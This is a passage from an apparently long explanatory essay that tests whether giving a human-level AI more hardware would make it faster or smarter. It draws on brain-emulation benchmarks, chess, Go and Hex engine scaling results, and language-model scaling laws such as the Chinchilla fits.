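The ratio of component speeds therefore gives only a rough upper limit on how much faster than a brain a machine could think, if the machine has at least as many working parts as the brain and equally good connections between them.

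### Simulated brains against the clock

The purest case of the same mind run faster would be a whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it wouldn't be an emulation, because it would produce the words by a different process. Nobody has emulated a human mind, and it is still unclear which biological details an emulation would need. But researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and the running times of those simulations give some idea of the computation involved.

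The best record of progress is for a much smaller network, a model of the roughly 100,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to run it faster. In 2014, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. By 2023, a single graphics card could simulate it in 0.27 seconds, and a cluster of 35 programmable chips took 0.05 seconds, 20 times faster than real time.

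Fixed delays then become the obstacle. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so running at 100 times real time leaves one microsecond per step. An older network link between computers takes 5 microseconds to deliver a message, and a modern one takes 0.5. One simulation program for GPUs launches four routines per step, each with a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds on the machine tested. These delays total at least 10 microseconds per step, which limits the program to about ten times real time however fast the GPU calculates.

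The speed of a brain simulation can depend heavily on how active the neurons are. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a simplified model of the fruit fly brain's 140,000 neurons on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which compute with spikes and keep memory next to the processing units. When they stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, only 0.3 percent of the network became active, and the simulation ran up to 81 times faster than real time. It ran slower than real time when every neuron fired ten times a second.

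Simulations of larger brains have all run slowly. In November 2025, GeekWire reported on a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 7.6 million cores. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and about half the synapses of a human brain.

| Simulated network | Neurons | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
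|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex (Senk and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 35 programmable chips | 0.05 seconds |
| Fruit fly, tasting sugar (Wang and colleagues) | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.012 seconds |
| Fruit fly, all neurons firing 40 times a second (Wang and colleagues) | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 4.8 seconds |
| Mouse cortex (GeekWire) | nearly 10 million | Fugaku | up to 32 seconds |
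| Human scale (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*) | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 seconds |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models differ in detail. The mouse model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, while the fly model treats each as a single point. Even so, the biggest machines ran slowest because researchers used the extra processors to simulate more neurons, as Gustafson would have expected.

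Feng and colleagues completed the latest human-scale run, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million of LineShine's cores. They don't give its speed relative to a living brain, but they did test whether more processors make a brain of fixed size run faster, as the argument's second premise requires. Going from 4,608 computers to 18,432 made the whole brain run almost 3.8 times as fast, or 94 percent of the ideal fourfold speed-up. A model of half a brain did nearly as well up to 9,216 computers. Doubling the number again made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because each computer had too little calculating to do while messages were in transit.

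The good results depend partly on nerves being slow. A signal in the simulated brain takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the software can send the message early, bundle it with others and keep computing. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster would have a thousandth as much real time to deliver each message.

LineShine also has little spare capacity to run a mind faster. The whole-brain run occupied 81 percent of the machine, and the model doesn't fit in memory on fewer than 4,608 computers, so even the world's leading supercomputer could hold only four such brains. The run sustained 24.4 petaflop/s, little more than 1 percent of the machine's Linpack score. Brain-like programs, at least, seem to fall near the unfavourable end of the range between supercomputer benchmarks, because they spend so much time fetching and forwarding small pieces of data.

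An emulation of a particular person would need even more memory. Feng and colleagues saved memory by having the software regenerate synapses from random numbers whenever it needed them. In a smaller test, this cut memory use from 65 percent of the original requirement to 22 percent. The method works because the model's connections are random within statistical limits and never change. A person's memories and skills presumably depend on particular connections, which an emulation would have to store and keep updating. The mouse model also leaves out the brain's ability to rewire itself.

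None of these programs was designed to run a mind quickly, and specialised hardware could be much faster. BrainScaleS, a German system that gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, runs 10,000 times faster than real time, which happens to match the supplement's estimate. So far it can hold only a reduced version of the square-millimetre network.

### What speed would cost an emulation

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed, because brains are so parallel. If each processor simulates a thousand neurons in turn, the owner can double the em's speed by buying twice as many processors and assigning 500 neurons to each.

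If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, an em running at a thousand times human speed needs a thousand times as much processing hardware as one running at human speed. It also does a thousand times as much thinking per day, so an hour's worth of thought costs the same at any speed. The same hardware could therefore run either one em at a thousand times human speed or a thousand ems at human speed.

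A single fast em needs less memory than many slower ones. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an em's speed doubles the computation it needs but leaves its memory about the same. A thousand separate ems need up to a thousand times the memory of one. This difference could matter a good deal, because Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity as one of the two main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

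Another bottleneck is the capacity of the connections between processors, which favours the thousand slower ems. Suppose each processor simulates a small cube of brain tissue. If the owner halves the sides of the cubes, there are eight times as many of them. Each contains an eighth of the neurons but has a quarter of the surface, so if signals enter and leave through the surface, each processor has to exchange twice as much data per neuron. Once every neuron has its own processor, there is little work left to divide among more of them. Cost may well rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson says, on hardware designed around this problem, but the half-brain results from LineShine suggest that it would stop doing so much sooner if the owner simply added general-purpose computers.

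Even if the hardware required grew only in proportion to speed, a fast emulation would need far too much of it with hardware like that of 2022. If 14,012 GPUs take 65 seconds to simulate one second, it would take about 910,000 to match a living brain's speed and 180 million to run 200 times faster. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, which are probably faster than the GPUs in that experiment, but not by enough to make this practical. If the first human-level AI were an emulation with similar needs, there would be no hardware overhang to speed it up. The argument works only if emulation becomes much more efficient or the AI is of a kind that needs far less computation than simulating a brain.

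### How far apart the parts can be

A fast mind also has to be small. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes one millisecond to cover 10 centimetres, most of the way across a human brain. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time. For a mind running a million times faster, the equivalent delay is one nanosecond, in which light covers only 30 centimetres. If the mind's parts were further apart than that, its signals would take longer, relative to its thinking speed, than a person's do.

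The permitted distance is 300 kilometres divided by the increase in speed, which gives 1.5 kilometres for Alexander's factor of 200, 300 metres for a factor of 1,000 and 30 metres for 10,000. These are upper limits. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, notes that signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which would reduce the limit for a factor of a million from 30 centimetres to 15. The chapter also gives signal speeds of 0.5 to 120 metres a second for nerve fibres, so a mind that mainly had to match the slower fibres could be much larger.

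At moderate speeds, network equipment is a bigger problem than distance. Light would travel 320 metres in the time LineShine needs for one hop, so most of the delay must come from the equipment. If one hop replaced each one-millisecond nerve signal, and computing took no time, the mind could run about 930 times faster than a person. Better equipment could raise this limit until the speed of light became the main constraint. Anders Sandberg writes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that processors could become several orders of magnitude faster before they reach physical limits, whereas communication already runs close to light speed.

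A machine 30 centimetres across that ran a million times faster than a brain would also produce a great deal of heat. The brain uses about 20 watts. If the machine used the same energy per operation, it would need 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. BrainScaleS, among the most efficient systems that Senk and colleagues discuss, uses more than ten thousand times as much energy per synaptic event as a brain.

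Fast minds would also need to be close together to converse naturally. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other. A person's reaction time is a tenth of a second, so such an em's would be a ten-thousandth of a second, just long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back.

### How much faster today's models are

Language models don't copy the brain's signalling, so output speed is a better basis for comparing them with people than component speed. GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, or about 560 words a second. That is about 225 times as fast as people speak (around 150 words a minute), 140 times as fast as they read silently (about 240 words a minute), and more than 800 times as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute.

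It isn't clear that any of these ratios measures thought. People can see at a glance that a chair won't fit through a door, while a model might need a page of working to reach the same conclusion. A fairer comparison is the time each takes to finish the same job.

In OpenAI's 2025 paper on GDPval, the set of professional tasks that Cerebras later used, experienced professionals took nearly seven hours per task on average. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes, about one ninetieth as long. GPT-4o, an older and much weaker model, was more than 300 times as fast as the professionals, so a high speed ratio may only mean that a model stops thinking too soon.

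In most cases the professionals' work was better than GPT-5's. The researchers therefore also estimated how long a job would take if a professional let the model try first, checked the result and redid the work when it wasn't good enough. Checking took almost two hours per task, and the ninetyfold speed advantage shrank to a factor of between 1.1 and 1.4. More capable models should raise this ratio, because fewer of their answers will need redoing, but it will stay low as long as a person spends two hours checking each one.

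A more recent estimate uses GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast service, which was 5.6 times as fast as Standard on these tasks. If Standard took about as long per task as GPT-5 had, Ultrafast would finish in less than a minute, roughly 500 times as fast as a professional. This assumption is loose, since newer models may spend more or less time on each task. But both estimates suggest that the fastest services are already hundreds of times faster than people at tasks they can do.

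A human-level language model would probably be much faster than a person from its first day, on the hardware its developer normally uses, whereas Alexander's AI begins at human speed and becomes fast only by moving to a larger machine. Extra processors would therefore have to speed up a language model that is already fast and already spends much of its time on delays that more processors don't remove.

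### Brain size and ability

Alexander's other suggestion was that a larger machine might make the AI smarter, as larger brains seem to do for animals and people.

Among people, brain size and intelligence are related, but only weakly. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in a 2019 study of more than 13,000 British adults. Squaring these correlations shows that brain volume accounts for about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in test scores. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, with little or no difference in average IQ.

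A weak correlation can still imply a large effect if hardware grows 200-fold. The standard deviation of brain volume is about 10%, and with a correlation of 0.19, a brain 10% larger goes with about three more IQ points. If the same rate continued, each doubling of brain volume would add about 21 points, almost exactly the figure that AI Impacts made up for its illustration. But no healthy adult has a brain even several times the usual size, so this extends the trend far beyond the data. The correlation also doesn't show that larger brains cause higher IQs, because genes or childhood health could affect both.

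Comparisons between species cover a wider range of brain sizes. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species. In one test, an animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of bumping into the front. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than size relative to the body. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size explains most of what people can do and chimpanzees can't, then tripling the hardware produced a very large gain in ability.

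Total brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, against 16 billion in the human cortex. Some parrots and crows have walnut-sized brains with small, tightly packed neurons, yet perform about as well as apes on certain problems. Human achievements also depend on language and on knowledge from earlier generations, so the comparison with chimpanzees probably overstates the effect of brain size.

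The larger difficulty is that all of these studies compare brains that grew to different sizes, each developing and learning with the neurons it had. Nobody has given an adult animal three times as many neurons and tested whether it became cleverer. A trained AI model moved to a larger computer keeps the same parameters and, with the same software, calculates the same answers. The closest equivalent to a bigger brain is a bigger model, which the owner would first have to train.

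## What more computing bought in chess, Go and forecasting

Game-playing programs can use extra computing power without new training. A chess program chooses its move by searching through possible continuations, so on a faster machine it can search more of them in the same time and often find a better move. Researchers can therefore measure how much extra computation improves play when the program stays the same, using the Elo rating, an accepted scale of ability.

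### How to read an Elo rating

If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the Elo system predicts that the stronger player will score, on average,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 79 points means an expected score of 61 percent, and a lead of 303 points means 85 percent. At 400 points the stronger player should score ten points for every one that the weaker player scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

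Only differences between ratings matter, so adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. The system also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a wider margin. That works well enough for chess but would fail completely for rock-paper-scissors.

### Doubling the search in chess

In a computer chess forum post, *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos tested a strong engine, Houdini 3, against itself. One copy could examine 4,000 positions per move and the other 2,000. After about 5,000 games, Laskos doubled both limits and started again, repeating this until the stronger copy was examining about four million positions per move.

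| Positions per move | Elo gain | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 85% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 77% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 69% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 66% |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 61% |

The eleven doublings add up to 1,920 points. A 200-fold increase, the ratio in Alexander's example, is about 7.6 doublings. It would have added nearly 1,600 points at the low end of this range of computing power and just over 1,000 at the high end.

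Other engines level off sooner. Hippke, who had earlier estimated that Stockfish 8 could match Kasparov on a 1994 processor, tested the same engine at much higher speeds in 2021. Doubling its thinking time from 45 seconds to 90 added about 14 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 52 percent. The engine played only 100 games at that level, so the margin of error is probably at least as large as the gain. But the gains in the other runs also shrank as the engine searched more positions.

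Diminishing returns had already appeared in the late 1970s, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested his chess machine, Belle, against versions of itself that looked one move further ahead. The version that looked three moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) scored 4 points out of 20 against the version that looked four ahead, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the version that looked five ahead. A rule of thumb at the time was that doubling a machine's speed added 100 rating points. Thompson found that the gains fell below this trend once Belle's rating passed about 2000, although 20-game matches were too short to measure the decline precisely. Deep Blue's designers later planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

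### An old program on a new computer

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) describes the closest chess equivalent to moving Alexander's AI to a supercomputer. Rebel 6, one of the best engines of the mid-1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, where it examined about 90,000 positions per move. Hippke ran it on a modern server, where according to the post it examined 17.5 million positions per move, almost 200 times as many. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. That put it 941 points behind Stockfish and gave it a rating of about 2689.

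Rebel had therefore gained 274 points, enough for an expected score of 83 percent against an opponent at its earlier rating. When Hippke slowed Stockfish 13 until it played evenly with Rebel, Stockfish needed to search only 20,000 positions per move, compared with Rebel's 16 million. Twenty-five years of better software had improved playing strength as much as searching 800 times as many positions.

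The 274-point figure is rough because the two ratings used to calculate it come from lists compiled decades apart. The time limit in the post also doesn't seem to fit the number of positions. At 1.5 million positions a second, about two seconds per move would give about three million positions, so the increase may have been nearer 35-fold than 200-fold. In that case each doubling added about 53 points instead of 36, which is still less than any step on the Houdini ladder.

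Part of that difference comes from the testing method. An engine that plays against a slower copy of itself searches everything its opponent does and a little more, so it can exploit nearly every mistake. Hippke notes that Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the developers' own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other, but by 379 in a list that includes many different engines.

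All these tests gave the engine more time or a faster processor, so they measure how much ability extra computation adds but leave out the losses that occur when many processors share the work. In *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, while eight processor threads working at once added 179. If each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of points over this range, the eight threads performed about as well as one thread with 5.5 times the thinking time.

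Efficiency improved in longer games, as Gustafson would have expected, because a bigger search gives each thread more to do. In fairly short games, the engine had to search about twice as many positions with 64 threads as with one to play equally well. The project's extrapolation suggests that more than 300 threads could still be 80 percent efficient at the time limits of major computer tournaments.

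### Less computing power needed, or less left to win?

The gains in chess might shrink because extra computation finds fewer good moves, or because there are fewer games left to win. Strong players usually draw from the normal opening position. The share of drawn games rose from 16 percent on the first step of the Houdini ladder to 33 percent on the fifth. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If they are right, two perfect players would always draw, and extra hardware would not improve either player's score.

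Laskos once predicted that further doublings would add nothing once engines reached a rating of 3700 to 3800. He withdrew such general statements in November 2020, in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*. He wrote that the gain from a doubling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. He also thought that a perfect player might have a lower rating than some imperfect ones. A program that looked up every position in a complete table would never lose, but it might treat all drawn positions alike and so draw with weaker opponents that a flawed engine could beat by setting traps.

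The choice of openings alone can more than double an engine's lead. In one-minute games with equal time, Stockfish 17 was 72 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 14 from balanced openings and 164 points ahead from openings that favoured one side. *Useful data* therefore also compares engines by time odds, meaning how much more time the weaker engine needs to play evenly. This measure doesn't depend on the definition of Elo. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 in ten-second games and an estimated 16 times as much in one-minute games, so it needed a larger advantage in computation in the longer games to make up for its weaker software.

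### AlphaGo on a larger machine

Alexander used AlphaGo's hardware as his starting point. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and gives ratings for AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. One neural network suggests promising moves and another estimates who is winning. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly following a promising line to its end, evaluating the position there and updating its estimates for the moves that led to it. It then plays the move it has explored most often.

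The team gave each version two seconds per move:

| Search threads | Ordinary processors | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, more than all the later ones together, probably because a single GPU couldn't keep up with 40 search threads. From 8 GPUs to 280, each doubling added 54 points on average. The last step, from 176 to 280, added points at a rate of 42 per doubling, but the larger machine won only 53 percent of direct games, with a margin of error from 39 to 67 percent.

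If AlphaGo had continued to gain 42 to 54 points per doubling, a machine with 56,000 GPUs, 200 times as large as the biggest one it ran on, would have added 320 to 410 points. AlphaGo would then have scored 86 to 91 percent against the version on the biggest machine, so it would still have lost some games.

Even this is probably generous. A single master computer stored the whole search tree and sent positions to the other machines, so it would have become a bottleneck. A search also works best when each new line can use what the last one found. With many threads, AlphaGo had to start new lines before the earlier results came back. To stop the threads from all exploring the same line, the program temporarily counted three imaginary losses against any line a thread was already following. This spread the threads out but also sent some of them to moves a single thread would have ignored.

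DeepMind gained far more by improving the program. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had a rating of 3739 and used 48 tensor processing units. By May 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Master, had reached 4858 on a single machine with four. The increase of about 1,100 points was roughly three times the gain estimated for the 200-fold larger machine.

Using more computation in one part of a program can also make the whole program worse. Silver and colleagues tried a larger version of AlphaGo's move-suggesting network. Without any search, it won 67 percent of its games against the standard network. Averaging its output over eight rotations and reflections of each position raised that to 69 percent but made it almost eight times slower. When AlphaGo used the larger network in its search, it won 55 percent of its games against the standard version, but only 5 percent when it also used the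 averaging. The slower method might have been practical on a much larger machine.

### Training and play in Hex

An owner can use computation to train a program or to let it search longer during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other. He chose Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board can be any size. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using the same basic method as AlphaZero, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. He rated these versions using about 700 million games between them, and anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

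Ten times as much training computation added about 500 points in the range between random and perfect play. A player with twice the training computation of its opponent won roughly two thirds of their games. Play improved smoothly, without the sudden jumps that might have occurred if the networks had needed some key insight, though Jones cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex.

Jones then varied the search during play on the 9×9 board, from one position per move to 512. For every tenfold increase in training, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. A 200-fold increase in computation during play could therefore replace about a 90-fold increase in training. This surprised Jones, who had thought computation during play was worth much less than computation in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move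 in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position.

For the owner of a finished AI, this is encouraging, because the extra hardware can do much of what a longer training run would have done. The substitution has limits, though. Each network's strength levelled off as its search grew. And the owner has to pay for the search again at every move, whereas training is a single expense. (Language models that write longer chains of reasoning before they answer make a similar trade.)

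The computation needed also rises quickly as problems get harder. Perfect play required seven times as much training computation each time the board grew by one row and one column. A 200-fold increase in computation would therefore not quite extend perfect play from a 6×6 board to a 9×9 board.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

A few studies have looked for similar patterns outside games. For *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from five fields and compared each system's performance with the computing power it used.

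| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73 to 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, performance rose by a fixed amount every time computing power grew tenfold, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing. The US weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit.

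Some of these estimates rest on little data. The protein figure comes from five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team checked reported how much computing they had used. The team had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because their data were too sparse or looked unreliable. The BP estimate also depends on the team's correction of 14 percentage points a year for the easiest oil fields having already been drilled.

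In MIT News' *Neil Thompson on computing power and innovation*, Neil Thompson points out that users also kept redesigning their methods to take advantage of 10 or 100 times as much power, rather than simply moving old programs to faster computers. This may be why computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation among chess programs, even though faster hardware in Hippke's experiment closed only 23 percent of the gap between Rebel on its Pentium and a modern Stockfish. Software and hardware improved over the same decades, so a statistical comparison attributes much of the new software's effect to computing power.

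Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power caused much of the progress, and they point out that organisations test its effect before buying more. A weather agency, for example, can let a forecast that must normally finish in one hour run for two and check whether it improves. Such tests support a causal effect but don't show how large it would be without new software. At the historical rate for chess, a 200-fold increase in computing power is worth about 560 points, twice what Rebel gained. Someone who moved a human-level AI to a larger machine overnight should expect a gain closer to Rebel's, unless the AI could redesign itself to use the new hardware.

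### Which scale matters

Whether a fixed gain from each tenfold increase in computation is a poor return depends partly on the scale. Elo points measure the logarithm of the odds, so a fixed number of points per tenfold increase means that the odds grow as a power of computation. At 242 points per tenfold increase, 200 times the computation gives odds of about 25 to 1. In Hex, at 500 points, doubling the computation more than doubles the odds. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) puts the exponent for Jones's Hex data at roughly 1.3, and finds that Connect Four and Pentago have exponents similar to each other but not to that of Hex.

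Jones describes a simple model in which a small advantage can win nearly every time. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, as in Hex. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a player with 2,000 draws beats a player with 10 in 99.5 percent of games, although its best number averages only a tenth higher, 0.9995 against 0.91. The odds of winning are what matter in a winner-take-all contest, but if the players were designing bridges and the number was the bridge's strength, the 200-fold increase in computation would hardly be worthwhile.

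The IQ example from AI Impacts is a reason not to dismiss logarithmic returns, since a gain that looks modest on one scale might let an AI solve problems that have defeated thousands of scientists. Oil exploration is a somewhat similar case. In the late 1970s, computers were too weak to solve the full equations for how seismic waves travel through rock, so companies pieced together a picture of the ground from flat slices. By 1982, they could model it in three dimensions. About 70 percent of wells succeed with three-dimensional methods, compared with 30 to 35 percent without them.

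The apparent gain in weather forecasting also depends on how it is measured. At the rate in the table, 200 times the computing power would reduce the error of a three-day forecast by about three quarters of a degree, which few people would notice. But by the same estimates, it would also make a forecast for four and a half days ahead about as accurate as the three-day forecast was before. The extra day and a half could be very valuable to a farmer or a power company.

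These examples show that a small gain can be valuable, but not that it usually is. The AI Impacts argument works only if many important problems are slightly too hard for the most capable people. If most important problems are much harder than that, or are held up by missing data rather than a lack of ability, an AI slightly better than the best scientist would solve few of them. Some tasks, such as chess, also have a limit beyond which extra ability doesn't improve results.

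The most direct test would be to give one unchanged AI system different amounts of computation to work on a large set of problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. If the system solved a few more problems with each doubling of computation, returns would be logarithmic on a scale people care about. If it solved almost none at first and then a large share after one or two further doublings, AI Impacts would be right to worry about small gains in ability. The problems would have to be chosen in advance, because a list of successes would not show how many attempts had failed.

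In games, ability could be measured by the handicap a player can overcome instead of by rating points. In a review of Hippke's post, the LessWrong user habryka asked how large a disadvantage in pieces a program could overcome with more computation. The AlphaGo paper allows a rough answer for Go. When weaker programs received four handicap stones against AlphaGo, which amounted to three free moves under the rules of that test, their ratings rose by about 460 to 600 points, or 150 to 200 per free move. At that rate, the 320 to 410 points that AlphaGo might have gained from a machine 200 times as large are worth about two free moves at the start of the game.

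## What more training computation buys

A finished language model has the same parameters on any machine, so adding processors doesn't make it larger. An owner who wants a larger model has to train a new one.

Training a more able successor would take months, even if the extra hardware became available overnight. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the largest runs up to 2030 will last two to nine months. With 200 times the hardware and the same schedule, a developer could train the successor with up to 200 times as much computation, minus losses to communication and oversized batches. The successor would be a different system with its own faults, so the developer would have to test it again.

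### How error falls with computation

Researchers usually judge this kind of training by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They average this error over many tokens.

The first influential formula for this error came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the model size and the amount of data well, the error followed a power law:

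error = constant / C^0.05

C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, removing about 11 percent of it. Alexander's factor of 200 removes 23 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude in computation, and details such as the model's depth or width made little difference.

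Under OpenAI's formula, a developer with 200 times the computation should train a model about 48 times larger on four times the data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should instead grow equally, each by a factor of 14 in this case. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

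*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice and lists later researchers' explanations for the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had left some parameters and some of the last layer's computation out of their counts, and had not adjusted their training settings to each model's size.

Either way, some of the extra computation goes into a larger model, which is slower and more expensive to run. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a model with 14 times as many parameters could write only about a quarter as fast, if it used all its parameters for every token.

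### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible error.

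The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to make its predictions inaccurate. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla.

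*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit to 217 of the smaller training runs. In all three fits, if the developer divides computation well between model size and data, the reducible error falls as C^(−ab/(a + b)). The last column of the table follows from this formula.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Computation needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
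| Hoffmann's team, before rounding | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 511 | 0.351 | 14,100 | 0.459 | 33 times |

These figures are far below the million in the OpenAI formula, mainly because that formula has no E and so treats all error as reducible. A higher E leaves less reducible error, which then seems to shrink faster. E is hard to estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the reducible error their formula predicts for Chinchilla.

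With these constants, Chinchilla's predicted error is 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Using 200 times the computation would remove 61 percent of the reducible part but lower the total error by only 5 percent, to 1.878. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token would rise from 13.9 percent to 15.3 percent, while even a perfect model would reach only 16.2 percent.

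### What a fall in error is worth

Experience suggests that a change from 13.9 to 15.3 percent is not trivial. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training computation at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-2's. By the OpenAI formula, that increase would remove only 37 percent of the error, yet GPT-2 wrote rudimentary text in 2019 and GPT-4 could solve sophisticated problems in 2023. Measured in doublings, a factor of 200 is a little more than half of the 10,000-fold increase. Better algorithms and data also contributed to GPT-4, so more hardware alone would have improved GPT-2 less.

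Small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It then has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task the model can complete at the same success rate, however small the error rate already is. This is only a rough guide, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes. Nobody has a reliable formula for turning a fall in prediction error into a fall in mistakes per step.

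Researchers can instead compare computation directly with test scores. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tried to predict scores on a collection of difficult language tasks for models trained with ten times as much computation as those he had used to fit the trend. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score and about 18 for individual tasks. A developer planning a larger training run can therefore forecast roughly how much the model will improve overall, but not which new abilities it will have.

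Composite indexes, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combine scores from many tests into one number. This reduces the noise from individual tests, but the indexes usually track progress over time, and much besides computation has changed in that time. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability. These depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

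### Reinforcement learning

Automatic checking matters because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to successful answers. An owner with spare hardware could use reinforcement learning to improve an existing model without training a larger one from scratch.

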